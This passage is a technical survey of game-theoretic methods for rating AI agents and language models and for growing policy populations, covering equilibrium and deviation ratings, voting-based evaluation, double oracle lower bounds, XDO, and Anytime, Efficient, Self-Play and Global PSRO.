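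If moves are either exact copies or completely different, the formula reduces to 1 minus the sum of X² over the groups of copies, where X is a group's total probability, so how a player splits probability within a group no longer affects the result. In Chicken, each driver's affinity entropy is 1 − (11/12)² − (1/12)² = 0.153 in the third equilibrium. In the one-sided equilibria it is 0, with or without the extra copy.

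Listing and comparing every equilibrium is impractical in a large game, so Liu and colleagues start each player at the mixture with the highest affinity entropy and add a large penalty for moving away from it. They then gradually reduce the penalty and follow the solution until it is close to a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, this leads to the third equilibrium with or without the copy.

The first test of the ratings was a simulation of how leaderboards influence model development. Each simulated model had its own level of ability in each of several skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of those skills. In every round, a new model entered only if it ranked first. Under Elo, models kept improving at whichever skill the prompts tested most, since that raised their average fastest. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models narrowed the range of skills further. Under equilibrium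 ratings, both models and prompts stayed varied. This supports the reasoning behind the method, but the simulation assumed that skills were independent and that developers cared only about the rating.

The second test used real answers from 17 models to 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The Elo and equilibrium rankings initially agreed to within a place or two. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. When they altered the copies slightly, the equilibrium ranking changed only gradually.

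The test is better evidence of resistance to copies than of which model was best. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have favoured its own answers, and all 17 models are now outdated. The result also depended on the choice of equilibrium. The game had at least 80 equilibria in which every player makes a single choice, and across these equilibria the king chose three different models. Liu and colleagues defend their selection by showing that, of 128 mixed equilibria they computed, it was the least risky if the players failed to coordinate on the same one.

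### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to pick a single equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal can tell the players what to do, and no player would gain on average by ignoring the signal and committing to one fixed choice. Linear inequalities describe all these equilibria, so linear programming can search them even with many players.

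The rating of a choice is the average gain from committing to it. The algorithm finds the ratings in rounds:

1. Among all coarse correlated equilibria, make the largest such gain as small as possible. It may be negative.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices that reach this maximum.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices without changing the fixed ratings.

In Chicken, the first round leads to a coin toss that decides who goes straight and who swerves. Both drivers then earn 0 on average. A driver who always swerves earns −1/2, and one who always goes straight earns (1 − 12)/2 = −5.5. These payoffs are their ratings. Adding a second copy of the driver who always goes straight gives that copy a rating of −5.5 too and changes nothing else.

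In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, the method rates Z at −2 whether there is one copy of Y or two, because it finds the lowest gain that Z can have and does not use entropy. In two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, deviation ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant.

Two methods can both be unaffected by copies and still give different ratings. Liu and colleagues' procedure rates both moves in Chicken at 0, while deviation ratings rate swerving far higher than going straight. Requiring that copies have no effect therefore rules out some methods but does not determine a ranking.

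Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 results from LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. Two players chose models and a third chose a task that separated those models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, each with its own strengths. Claude, for example, did well at generating code and Gemini at summarising. Marris and colleagues regard the tie as the right answer when no model is best at everything, but the tie doesn't help a buyer who needs one model for a mixture of tasks.

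They also tested whether better ratings produce better populations. Starting with eight random policies per player, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They measured progress by how much players could gain by deviating in the full game, which they could calculate exactly because the games were small. Both uniform averages and deviation ratings reduced this gain in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings reduced it in a game that was not zero-sum.

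### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst and combines the rankings with an election rule. They reject the idea that an opponent should choose the tasks. Since only the order within a task counts, a game with scores below −10,000 has no more influence than any other, and the scores don't need to be scaled. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a huge one.

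They tried nine election rules and favour maximal lotteries, which are closely related to Nash averaging. For each pair of agents, this rule takes the number of tasks on which the first does better and subtracts the number on which the second does better. The results form the payoff table of a symmetric zero-sum game between agents, and the equilibrium of that game is the maximal lottery. If one agent beats each of the others on a majority of tasks, it gets all the weight. As with Nash averaging, copies of agents make no difference, but every task keeps its vote.

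In the example with three tasks, A beats both B and C by two votes to one and wins. Adding the variant of task 3 gives a second vote for the order C, B, A, so every pair splits two votes to two and all three agents tie. Nash averaging tied A and C in both cases. Among the eight Atari programs, all nine election rules ranked Rainbow first, while Nash averaging produced a four-way tie.

The two approaches differ most over whether adding copies of a task should change the results. Lanctot and colleagues want it to, so that evaluators can give more weight to tasks they consider important. Liu and colleagues object that this is unsafe when anyone can submit prompts. Fleisig and colleagues' experiments support the objection for leaderboards that pool votes. In their experiments, adding up to 10,000 Hungarian comparisons of existing kinds lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. The case for letting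 every task count is stronger when the set of tasks is fixed and carefully chosen.

Voting also works with very incomplete records. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances, by 52,958 people. A full payoff table would have to cover about 10³³ combinations of players. Three of the five election rules they tested predicted the order of finish in new games significantly better than Elo, while one did significantly worse.

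Elo can still be a reasonable choice in practice despite its known faults. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for deciding which agents and tasks to test next, to find the right ranking from as few results as possible. Elo was consistently reliable. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a voting method that looks for the ranking with the fewest disagreements, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on Atari results. However, the artificial data came from random variations on a single true ranking, where Elo should do well. That data does not show how Elo would perform if the agents formed cycles or someone had filled the pool with copies.

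## Why the population can grow very slowly

The payoff table holds only results between policies already in the population, so adding a best response to the meta-strategy may not make the population much harder to exploit in the full game. In the four-strategy game, adding paper and scissors along the way took only two extra rounds. In other games, the number of extra rounds can be exponential.

### The bigger-number game

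The main examples in Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm's *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* start from a game in which two players each choose a number at the same time. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one, and the other player loses the same amount. Equal numbers are a draw.

Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 7. Since 7 beats every other number, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 7. Double oracle starts with only 0 in the population and adds an exact best response at each step. Against 0, the number 1 earns 2 points and the numbers from 2 to 7 earn 1 each, so the oracle returns 1. In the new meta-game, 1 beats 0 and gets all the weight in the equilibrium, so the oracle returns 2, and so on. The population reaches 7 after seven additions and then contains every number. The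 exploitability of its equilibrium stays at 2 until 7 is added, then drops to 0.

No choice of weights, including equal or equilibrium weights, can speed this up. Take any mixture of the numbers in the population, and let s be the highest number with positive weight and w its weight. The number s + 1 earns 2 against s and 1 against everything lower, so it averages 1 + w. Any number above s + 1 earns exactly 1. The best response is therefore never higher than s + 1, so the highest number in the population rises by at most one per round.

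The population is also useless as an approximation of the equilibrium until it contains 7. Because 7 beats every other number by at least 1, every mixture without it has an exploitability of at least 1.

### How a short game hides a long climb

Seven rounds is not many, but a few binary choices can produce many different numbers. Suppose each player builds a binary number by choosing k digits from left to right without seeing the opponent's digits. Three digits give the eight numbers above, and 20 digits give 1,048,576.

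The rules stay short because scoring the game only requires the difference d between the two numbers so far. After each pair of digits,

new d = 2d + (first player's digit − second player's digit).

If d is 1, it stays at 1 only when the leader chooses 0 and the opponent chooses 1, as happens with 100 and 011, the binary forms of 4 and 3. Once d reaches 2, its next value is at least 3, so the leader will win by more than one. The state therefore only needs to record whether d is 0, 1, −1, above 1 or below −1. A game with 20 digits needs at most about 100 states, but each player has over a million policies.

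Double oracle moves up through those policies one at a time. If both players start from random numbers, the higher one is on average two thirds of the way up, which leaves about 350,000 rounds for 20 digits. Each extra digit doubles the number of rounds.

### How much depends on ties

Zhang and Sandholm prove exponential lower bounds on the number of rounds double oracle needs in five families of games. In the table, "worst" means the proof assumes whichever choice makes the run longest, and "any" means the bound holds for every choice. Double oracle needs exponentially many rounds to bring the gain from deviating below the value in the last column.

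| Game | Both players see the state | Tree | Policies in smallest equilibrium | Start | Ties between equilibria | Ties between best responses | Slow below a gain of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the string | Yes | No | 2ᵏ | Any | Any | Any | About 1/2ᵏ |
| Bigger number | No | No | 1 | Random | None | None | A constant |
| Bigger number, every win worth 1 | Yes | No | 1 | Random | None | Worst | A constant |
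| Incrementing game | No | Yes | 1 | Worst | Worst | Any | Order 1/k |
| One of k small games | Yes | Yes | 2 | Worst | Worst | Worst | Order 1/k |

All of these games are zero-sum except the incrementing game, in which a player gains only by choosing exactly one more than the opponent. In a tree, such as the usual description of poker, every sequence of moves leads to its own position. The other descriptions let different sequences lead to the same position, as the rule for d does, and can be exponentially shorter than a tree.

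The number of additions needed depends heavily on how the oracle breaks ties. If every win is worth 1, all the numbers above the current highest are equally good responses to it. An oracle that always picks the lowest of them climbs one step at a time. An oracle that picks among them at random needs 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7 ≈ 2.6 additions on average to get from 0 to 7, and about 14 to get from 0 to the largest number with 20 binary digits.

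The result for the last game in the table is even more sensitive to its assumptions. Chance selects one of k small games, and in the proof, the second player repeatedly adds responses that gain nothing. The example fails if the program adds a response only when it gains at least some fixed amount, although that rule does not affect the other four. This is the paper's only exponential example for zero-sum games written as trees, the case closest to poker. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether such an example exists under weaker assumptions.

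### When the equilibrium itself is large

The game Guess the string is slow for a different reason. One player chooses a string of k binary digits, and the other wins only by guessing the whole string. Every equilibrium uses all 2ᵏ strings, so any method that mixes whole stored policies needs an enormous population to represent an equilibrium exactly.

The population reaches an approximate equilibrium much sooner, though. The first player adds a new string, the second adds the same string to guess it, and after about 2t rounds both hold the same t strings. If both choose among these with equal probability, the guesser is right 1/t of the time. The other player could gain 2/t by switching to an unlisted string, while the guesser could gain nothing by switching. Exploitability, the average of these two gains, is therefore 1/t, and it falls to 0.01 after about 200 rounds whatever k is. In the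 bigger-number game, a single policy is enough for an exact equilibrium, but the population makes no comparable progress before finding it.

Equilibria can also have large supports in games that weren't specially constructed to produce them. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that the equilibrium of a symmetric game with random payoffs typically uses about half of the strategies. Double oracle then has to add at least those strategies to find the equilibrium.

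### A limit on every solver that uses only the table

Progress in the bigger-number game is slow under any weights. In other games good weights exist, but a solver cannot find them from the payoff table alone. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about solvers that use only the table, including Nash solvers, equal weights and replicator dynamics.

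According to their first theorem, for any such solver, any starting policy and any N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO, even with exact responses, either never obtains a population that contains an equilibrium or has to add every policy first.

The proof fills in the game while the solver runs. The solver's weights cannot depend on results outside its table, so those results can be chosen after it has returned a mixture. Each new policy has three properties:

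- It is the best response to the current mixture.
- It was not a best response to any earlier mixture, so it could not have entered sooner.
- It beats every policy already present.

The last policy therefore beats all the others and is an equilibrium on its own. If an existing policy already does well enough against the current mixture, the oracle returns that policy and the round adds nothing new to the population, so a solver that keeps producing such mixtures never finishes.

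The bigger-number game gives this result when the starting policy is 0, and the same game does so for every solver. The second theorem constructs games in which a chosen solver performs this badly, while different weights reach an equilibrium within S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of policies in the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues built such games with 100 policies, and the better weights needed three rounds when S was 1. But finding those weights requires the payoffs of the full game.

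The four-strategy game shows the same effect on a small scale. Suppose the population is rock and paper. The best response depends on the weight given to rock:

| Weight on rock | Best response | Population exploitability after adding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | Scissors | 2/5 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.4 | Fourth | 0 |
| Above 0.4 | Paper | 2/5 |

The equilibrium of rock and paper puts all its weight on paper, so the oracle returns scissors. Population exploitability was already 2/5, because a mixture with weight 0.35 on rock and the rest on paper limits every opponent to 2/5, and adding scissors does not change it. The solver cannot identify the narrow middle range of rock weights as useful, because its payoff table does not include the fourth strategy.

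### Testing candidates before adding them

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Global PSRO, tries several responses and measures what each would do for the population. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose K mixtures of the population. One comes from an ordinary solver, such as a Nash solver, and the rest are random.
2. Train a response to each mixture.
3. For each response, estimate the population exploitability that would result from adding it.
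4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the best response to the least exploitable mixture of the enlarged population.

With rock and paper, one random mixture in ten falls in the useful range. The experiments used K = 16, and at least one of 15 random mixtures falls there 79% of the time. In this game, the second policy added in step 4 would find the fourth strategy anyway. Anytime PSRO, which the next section covers, makes that same addition.

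Training 16 separate networks in every round would take a lot of compute, so a single network learns all the responses, as in NeuPL. A second shared network learns to attack the 16 enlarged populations, while a regret-minimising procedure adjusts the weights of each population to resist the attack. The resulting estimate of exploitability can be too low if the attacker is poorly trained. To catch this, the program also tests the attacker against the old population's best mixture and adds a penalty if it scores below the old estimate. The penalty is largest when the enlarged population hardly uses the new policy, because the population's exploitability should then have barely changed.

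Zhang and colleagues compared methods using the same number of simulated steps and four runs each. The table gives the estimated population exploitability in the largest game, 13-card Goofspiel.

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 38.4 million | After 153.6 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, Nash weights | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.230 |
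| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, Nash weights | 0.337 | 0.298 | 0.142 |

Global PSRO did better after a quarter of the steps than PSRO with Nash weights did at the end. The best final result for any other method was 0.132, from a version of NeuPL with different weights. These figures contain noticeable errors. Adding policies can never raise a population's true exploitability, but the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 million and 96 million steps. Global PSRO's lead at the end is still larger than that rise.

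Global PSRO also did better in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and five-card Goofspiel. In Kuhn poker, which is so small that the population soon covers most of the game, Nash weights did about as well or slightly better. In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, performance dropped most from training only the ordinary solver's response and from picking a candidate at random. This suggests the gain comes mainly from the selection rather than the shared networks.

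Comparing methods by step count partly hides the extra computation that Global PSRO needs. In 13-card Goofspiel, a round of Global PSRO uses 2.4 million steps to train candidates and another 2.4 million to evaluate them. It adds two policies, so it uses as many training steps per policy as ordinary PSRO. But the 16 candidates share the training steps, so each gets 150,000 on average, and the method depends on the shared network to transfer skills between them. Counting simulator steps also leaves out the extra computation for 16 sets of weights.

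There is a bound on the number of additions, but only for games built like those in the proof. If c is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture draws out a given missing equilibrium policy, the expected number is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1)).

With S = 1 and K = 16, this is about 4.5 if c is 0.1 and about 16 if c is 0.01, but nobody knows c in advance.

The method is still slow in the bigger-number game. Each candidate is a best response to some mixture of existing numbers, so the first number added in a round can exceed the current highest by at most one, and the second by at most two. Getting from 0 to 7 therefore takes at least four rounds, and getting from 0 to the highest number with 20 binary digits takes more than 500,000.

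### Mixing at every decision

PSRO can mix only whole policies. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) remove this limit in *XDO*, or extensive-form double oracle. In each situation, a player may use any move that at least one policy in the population would make there. The algorithm solves this restricted game, finds the best response to the solution in the full game, and adds that response's moves to those allowed.

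Suppose the first player chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors games, and both players then play it, knowing which one it is. The second player's policy has to specify a move for each game, so there are nine policies. McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO on this game with exact responses from random starting populations, and it added all nine in 122 of 150 trials. Each further game would triple the number of policies. For XDO, three policies are enough to supply every move, however many games there are: one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors.

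A single response can also add useful moves in many places at once. In another example, chance selects one of k copies of a matching game with n moves. XDO finishes within 2n rounds regardless of k, while PSRO is generally guaranteed to finish only within 2nᵏ. For ten copies with three moves, these upper bounds are 6 and 118,098 rounds, though PSRO may finish much sooner than its bound. But if the copies have slightly different payoffs, and so different equilibria, PSRO can need at least k(n − 1) + 1 policies, or 21 here, because a smaller population does not have enough weights to set all the probabilities separately.

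In any two-player zero-sum game, XDO takes at most as many rounds as there are situations the players can distinguish, including those at the end of the game. This is because, until XDO finishes, a best response that gains anything must use a move missing from the restricted game, and that move opens at least one new situation. The corresponding upper bound on rounds for PSRO grows exponentially with the number of situations.

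XDO's guarantee does not help with the bigger-number game either. Its bound is polynomial in the size of the written-out game tree, which may be exponentially larger than the rules. In this game, a player's situation includes the digits that player has already chosen, so 20 digits produce over a million situations.

In Leduc poker with exact responses, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO after 150. Each XDO round takes longer, though, because it solves a sequential game that can grow to the size of the original, rather than a table as in PSRO. If the equilibrium requires most of the moves, solving the original game directly is quicker.

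Tang and colleagues found another problem with how precisely XDO solves each restricted game. In the version they analysed, the permitted error halves every round. The solver's error falls with the square root of the number of steps, so each halving takes four times as many steps, and ten rounds multiply the work by about a million. The total work can therefore be exponential even though the number of rounds is not. In their poker experiments, McAleer and colleagues reduced the permitted error by only 2% per round, which multiplies the work by about 57 over 100 rounds. Tang and colleagues instead look for a best response after a fixed number of solver steps. This makes the total work polynomial in the number of situations, and with a best-response search every 50 steps, their method beat XDO by a wide margin in Leduc poker.

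For games too large to list in full, McAleer and colleagues proposed a neural version of XDO that chooses, at each decision, which policy in the population makes the next move. Solving the restricted game then becomes a separate reinforcement-learning problem. Neural XDO beat PSRO in a form of Leduc poker with 20 copies of every action, but by a smaller margin than exact XDO did, because solving the restricted game took so much of the training.

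### Why many runs finish sooner

In practice, double oracle needs far fewer rounds than in these worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm themselves observe that it usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to list. In McMahan and colleagues' robot problem, it took 15 and 30 rounds.

A population can play strongly and still be highly exploitable, however. In the bigger-number game with 20 digits, a population that has reached 500,000 beats every opponent it has met but loses to more than half of the available numbers. In a large game, a learned attacker might fail to find the opponents that beat the population, so a short run doesn't prove that the population was close to equilibrium.

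Progress can also be faster, partly because learned responses are inexact. In the bigger-number game, an oracle that returned a random number above the current highest would need as few additions as in the version with ties. Many games also need few policies or moves. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that small sets of strategies are enough in many benchmark games, and research on the structure of real games suggests that cycles shrink near the highest skill levels. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives an example from Texas hold'em, where a player with the weakest cards who faces a large bet always folds at equilibrium, so a method that adds moves one by one may never have to explore what follows a call.

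*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) gives conditions under which the population provably stays small. Each player has N strategies, including an unknown core of r strategies. Every core strategy earns at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and every other strategy earns at most some fixed amount below 1. The researchers have in mind debates between language models, where most possible strings of words are not arguments.

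Their algorithm is a variant of double oracle. For each strategy in its current set, it finds the best response to what the opponent did when that strategy was likely to be played, and adds that response to the set. A strategy outside the core can never be such a response, because any core strategy would have earned more. The set therefore never has more than r members, not counting an arbitrary starting strategy.

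The algorithm bounds swap regret, the amount a player could have gained by consistently replacing each strategy with another. After T steps, the bound is of order √(T r³ log r). It does not depend on N, and neither does the running time per step, provided an oracle can search all N strategies in one call. If every player's average swap regret approaches zero, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from the recommendations of a shared signal. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies then also approach a Nash equilibrium.

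As printed, though, the algorithm searches for new strategies only during the first log T steps. If the opponent changes its play later, the best response may be a core strategy that was never added, in which case the bound fails. Continuing the search throughout the run repairs the argument when a core exists. Buzaglo and colleagues report no experiments.

Having a small core is also a stronger requirement than having a small equilibrium. In the bigger-number game, the equilibrium uses only 7, but 1 is the best response to 0, 2 to 1, and so on, so a core would have to contain every number from 1 to 7. In the four-strategy game, it would have to contain rock, paper and scissors, although the equilibrium uses none of them. The theorem thus explains why an oracle need not spend rounds on nonsense policies, but it does not rule out a long series of reasonable policies that each beat the one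 before.

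## Why the equilibrium mixture can become easier to beat during training

Double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the full game only if it runs to the end. In a large game that can take too many rounds, so researchers usually stop when the computing budget runs out and use the equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far. That mixture can be easier to beat than the single policy the run started with.

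### A new policy that makes things worse

Suppose a symmetric game has three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A by 0.1, C beats B by 1, and A and C tie. Double oracle starts with A.

| Population | Meta-game equilibrium | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Its exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 0.1 | A | 0.1 |
| A, B | B | 1 | 10/11 A, 1/11 B | 1/11 |
| A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

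B is the best response to A. Once B joins the population, it beats everything else in the payoff table, so the equilibrium mixture puts all its weight on B. But C, which is not in the table, earns 1 against B. The new mixture beats the old one but is ten times as exploitable.

The population still contains A, so it has not become worse. If the weight on A is x, B earns 0.1x against the mixture and C earns 1 − x. The larger of these payoffs is smallest at x = 10/11, where both are 1/11. A Nash solver does not return this mixture, because B beats it and C is not in the table.

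McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game of the same kind, in which B beats A by 1 and C beats B by 2. When they ran double oracle on a nine-strategy version, exploitability rose in every round except the last.

### Weights against an unrestricted opponent

The remedy is to choose the weights against an opponent who may use any policy in the full game:

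minimise over p (max over π of U(π, p)),

where p is a mixture of the population, π is any policy in the full game, and U(π, p) is what π earns against p. The minimum is the population exploitability. If the full payoff table is available, the earlier linear programme finds these weights, with one constraint for every policy in the full game instead of one for every member of the population. McAleer and colleagues call double oracle with these weights anytime double oracle. In an asymmetric game, it solves the problem once for each player.

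With exact responses, the minimum exploitability across the population's mixtures cannot rise as the population grows, because the old mixtures remain available and the opponent's options stay the same.

The loop also ends at an equilibrium. Suppose every best response to the chosen mixture p is already in the population, and let v be what those responses earn against p. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a mixture q of these best responses that earns at least v against every member of the population. Since q consists of members, it also earns at least v against itself. A strategy earns 0 against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game, so v is 0 and p is an equilibrium. Each earlier round adds a policy, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of policies in the full game.

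This proof requires the oracle to return a new policy whenever one is among the best responses. In the example, B and C both earn 1/11 against the mixture of A and B. If the oracle returned B, which is already in the population, the loop would repeat the same round forever. Such ties are common because the least exploitable mixture usually balances several threats. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement-learning oracle may have trouble finding a new response.

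These weights don't guarantee fast progress either. In the bigger-number game, population exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3 and then to 10/9 as the numbers 1 and 2 join the population, but numbers join only one at a time under any weights. Wang and colleagues note that anytime double oracle has no known bound on how quickly its error shrinks.

### Anytime PSRO

A large game has too many policies to write down a constraint for each one. McAleer and colleagues therefore considered adjusting the mixture's weights step by step. At each step, an oracle finds the best response to the current mixture, and a method such as multiplicative weights shifts weight to the policies that do best against that response. The exploitability of the average mixture then exceeds the population exploitability by at most the average regret. If this excess is at most ε in every round, exploitability never rises by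 more than ε from one round to the next.

The difficulty is the number of best responses required. Guaranteeing an error of 0.05 for 20 policies takes about 2,400 steps, and each step would require a complete training run, all within a single round.

Anytime PSRO keeps one opponent and trains it a little at a time. For each player, a round goes as follows:

1. Give every policy in the player's population the same weight, and create a new opponent network.
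2. Train the opponent for a short time against policies drawn with these weights.
3. Move weight towards the policies that have done well against the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training budget runs out, then add the opponent to the other player's population.

Step 3 uses the results of the training games, so the method needs no payoff table. In experiments with neural networks, McAleer and colleagues updated the mixture weights on every tenth training iteration and judged each policy by its last 1,000 games.

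The guarantee does not hold when the opponent is learned, because the weights protect only against what that opponent has learned. In the three-strategy game, an opponent that never discovers C will end up playing B. The best reply to B within the population is also B, so all the weight moves to B and exploitability is 1, as in ordinary PSRO. The opponent's task is also harder than in PSRO because the mixture it faces keeps changing.

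McAleer and colleagues found that anytime double oracle had much lower exploitability than double oracle in random games with 500 strategies. With deep reinforcement learning, Anytime PSRO did about as well as PSRO in Leduc poker, though its exploitability fluctuated less, and did better in 13-card Goofspiel. The difference was largest in a game where players choose points on a continuous surface. PSRO needed about 5 million training games to get back to the exploitability of its random starting policy, while Anytime PSRO's exploitability stayed below PSRO's throughout. These comparisons exclude the 1,000 to 3,000 games per pair of policies that PSRO needed to fill its payoff table, so they understate the total number of games it required.

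### Efficient PSRO

*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at the same time as Anytime PSRO. It also trains a new policy while adjusting the weights on its opponents, but differs from Anytime PSRO in two ways.

It trains several policies in parallel, as Pipeline PSRO does, and adjusts a separate set of opponent weights for each of them.

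It also chooses the starting weights for each round instead of making them equal. It looks for weights on the enlarged population that would have earned as much as the old mixture against the previous round's average opponent, which takes a few games between that opponent and the newest member. Giving the newest member no weight would meet this condition trivially, so the program adds a bonus for the entropy of the weights. The learner's network also carries over from the previous round.

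If each round finds an exact equilibrium between the unrestricted learner and the population, exploitability cannot rise, for the same reason as in anytime double oracle. Zhou and colleagues also claim that their method always explores more efficiently than PSRO. Their proof compares how the two methods weight the same population, but the methods add different policies, so PSRO could still do better in a later round.

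Their regret bound also has a mistake. For a population of k policies, they give the average regret after T steps as at most √(ln[k(k + 1)/2] / 2T). The proof replaces the sum √ln 1 + … + √ln k with the smaller number √ln(1 + … + k). For k = 3, the sum is 1.88 and the replacement is 1.34. Correcting this step with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality changes ln[k(k + 1)/2] to ln(k!), which makes the bound about 6.5 times as large for 100 policies. The convergence rate they state also assumes that the learner behaves like multiplicative weights over every policy in the full game, which nobody has shown for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

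In Kuhn and Leduc poker, Zhou and colleagues reported that their method reached exploitability similar to that of earlier PSRO methods. Compared with those that trained one policy at a time, it took less than a fiftieth of the time and used less than a tenth of the games. Most of the saving in games comes from leaving out the payoff table. By their count, training 100 policies took 1 million games, and filling the table at 1,000 games per pair took another 10 million.

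Parallel training also helped. In a game with seven separate regions that a good population should cover, Efficient PSRO reached the centre of all seven, while a version without parallel training reached none of the centres.

### Adding a policy that is hard to exploit

Anytime PSRO and Efficient PSRO choose better weights, but they still add only best responses. A best response can be deterministic, while an equilibrium strategy often has to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, adding paper to a population containing only rock lowers the population exploitability from 1 to 1/3. Adding instead a policy that plays rock 30% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 40% lowers it to 0.1 or less, even though that policy only roughly matches the equilibrium.

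McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, therefore add a second kind of policy. In each round, three processes run together for each player:

- An opponent trains against a mixture of the player's population and a new policy.
- The new policy trains against that opponent.
- The weights on the population and the new policy shift towards whatever does well against the opponent.

At the end of the round, each player adds two policies: the best response trained against the other player's mixture, as in Anytime PSRO, and the average of its own new policy over the round. Averaging matters because the new policy is close to a pure response to the current opponent at any moment, but moves through several such responses during the round. The average combines them, much as in fictitious play. In the neural version, a separate network learns the average by imitating recorded decisions.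 The new policy can learn from games that other policies play, so the method needs no more games than Anytime PSRO, though it takes more computation.

The paper illustrates the benefit with a cycle of six strategies in which each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. It argues that methods adding only pure responses must add all six, but an equal mixture of the first, third and fifth is already an equilibrium. The argument does hold for cycles of odd length. With seven strategies, for example, the only equilibrium uses all of them equally.

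In tests with tabular learning, self-play PSRO beat PSRO and Anytime PSRO in Leduc poker, small versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, and four rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The Leduc comparison favours it somewhat, because McAleer and colleagues tuned it on that game and kept Anytime PSRO's older settings. With neural networks, it had a clear early lead in Liar's Dice, Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. Self-play PSRO still beat Anytime PSRO, but by less, when it added the last version of the new policy instead of its average.

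Self-play PSRO does not always keep its lead over Anytime PSRO. It tended to level off at a higher exploitability, and its exploitability sometimes rose slightly. Good mixture weights are harder to find when one of the policies is still changing. McAleer and colleagues dealt with this by switching to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, but they had no rule for when to switch. The averaged policy is also not guaranteed to come close to an equilibrium.

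### Results from 2026

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on 13-card Goofspiel, Anytime PSRO's advantage over PSRO with Nash weights came mostly early in training. PSRO with Nash weights needed between 96 million and 115 million steps to reach the level Anytime PSRO reached in 38.4 million. Anytime PSRO then improved little, and the two finished almost level, well behind Global PSRO. The comparison scored every population with its best weights, so it didn't measure the benefit of avoiding a bad final mixture.

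Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that such a plateau can occur because the number of training games per round is fixed, so each policy gets fewer games as the population grows. McAleer and colleagues trained each opponent in Leduc poker for 100,000 games. With 100 equally weighted policies, each would play only 1,000 of those games, so the average of its last 1,000 results would include games from when the opponent had learned almost nothing.

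Liu and colleagues limit the population to a window of about 30 policies. When the window is full, the program uses results from training to sort the policies into layers. The top layer is the support of the equilibrium, the next is the support of the equilibrium among the remaining policies, and so on. The program then removes the policy with the least weight in the bottom layer. The window improved Anytime PSRO substantially in Goofspiel and slightly in Leduc poker. Without it, Anytime PSRO was the best of the existing methods they tested in two-player Goofspiel, but a method that rewards varied behaviour was better in Leduc poker. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested Efficient PSRO or self-play PSRO.

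Removing policies gives up the guarantee that population exploitability never rises. If the population consists of A and B from the three-strategy game, the sorting puts A at the bottom because A loses to B. Removing A would raise population exploitability from 1/11 to 1.

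## Other ways of weighting opponents

A Nash solver often gives no weight to most of the population. Lanctot and colleagues objected in 2017 that a policy trained against the resulting mixture learns nothing about situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. If the equilibrium strategies in a poker game never include a large bet, the new policy never practices responding to one, and it may respond badly when a weaker player bets that way. In games that are not zero-sum, a policy may also adapt too closely to one of several equilibria.

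Leaving some opponents out of training affects a single policy more than the population, because a policy that exploits the resulting weakness can be added in a later round. Equal weighting would train the new policy against every opponent, but it doesn't use the payoff table, so a policy that always loses gets as much weight as the strongest one.

### A minimum weight for every policy

Lanctot and colleagues compromised by keeping the solver but guaranteeing every policy a minimum weight. In a population of K trained policies plus the initial random one, each gets at least g/(K + 1), where g is between 0 and 1. Setting g to 0 leaves the solver unrestricted, and setting it to 1 forces equal weights.

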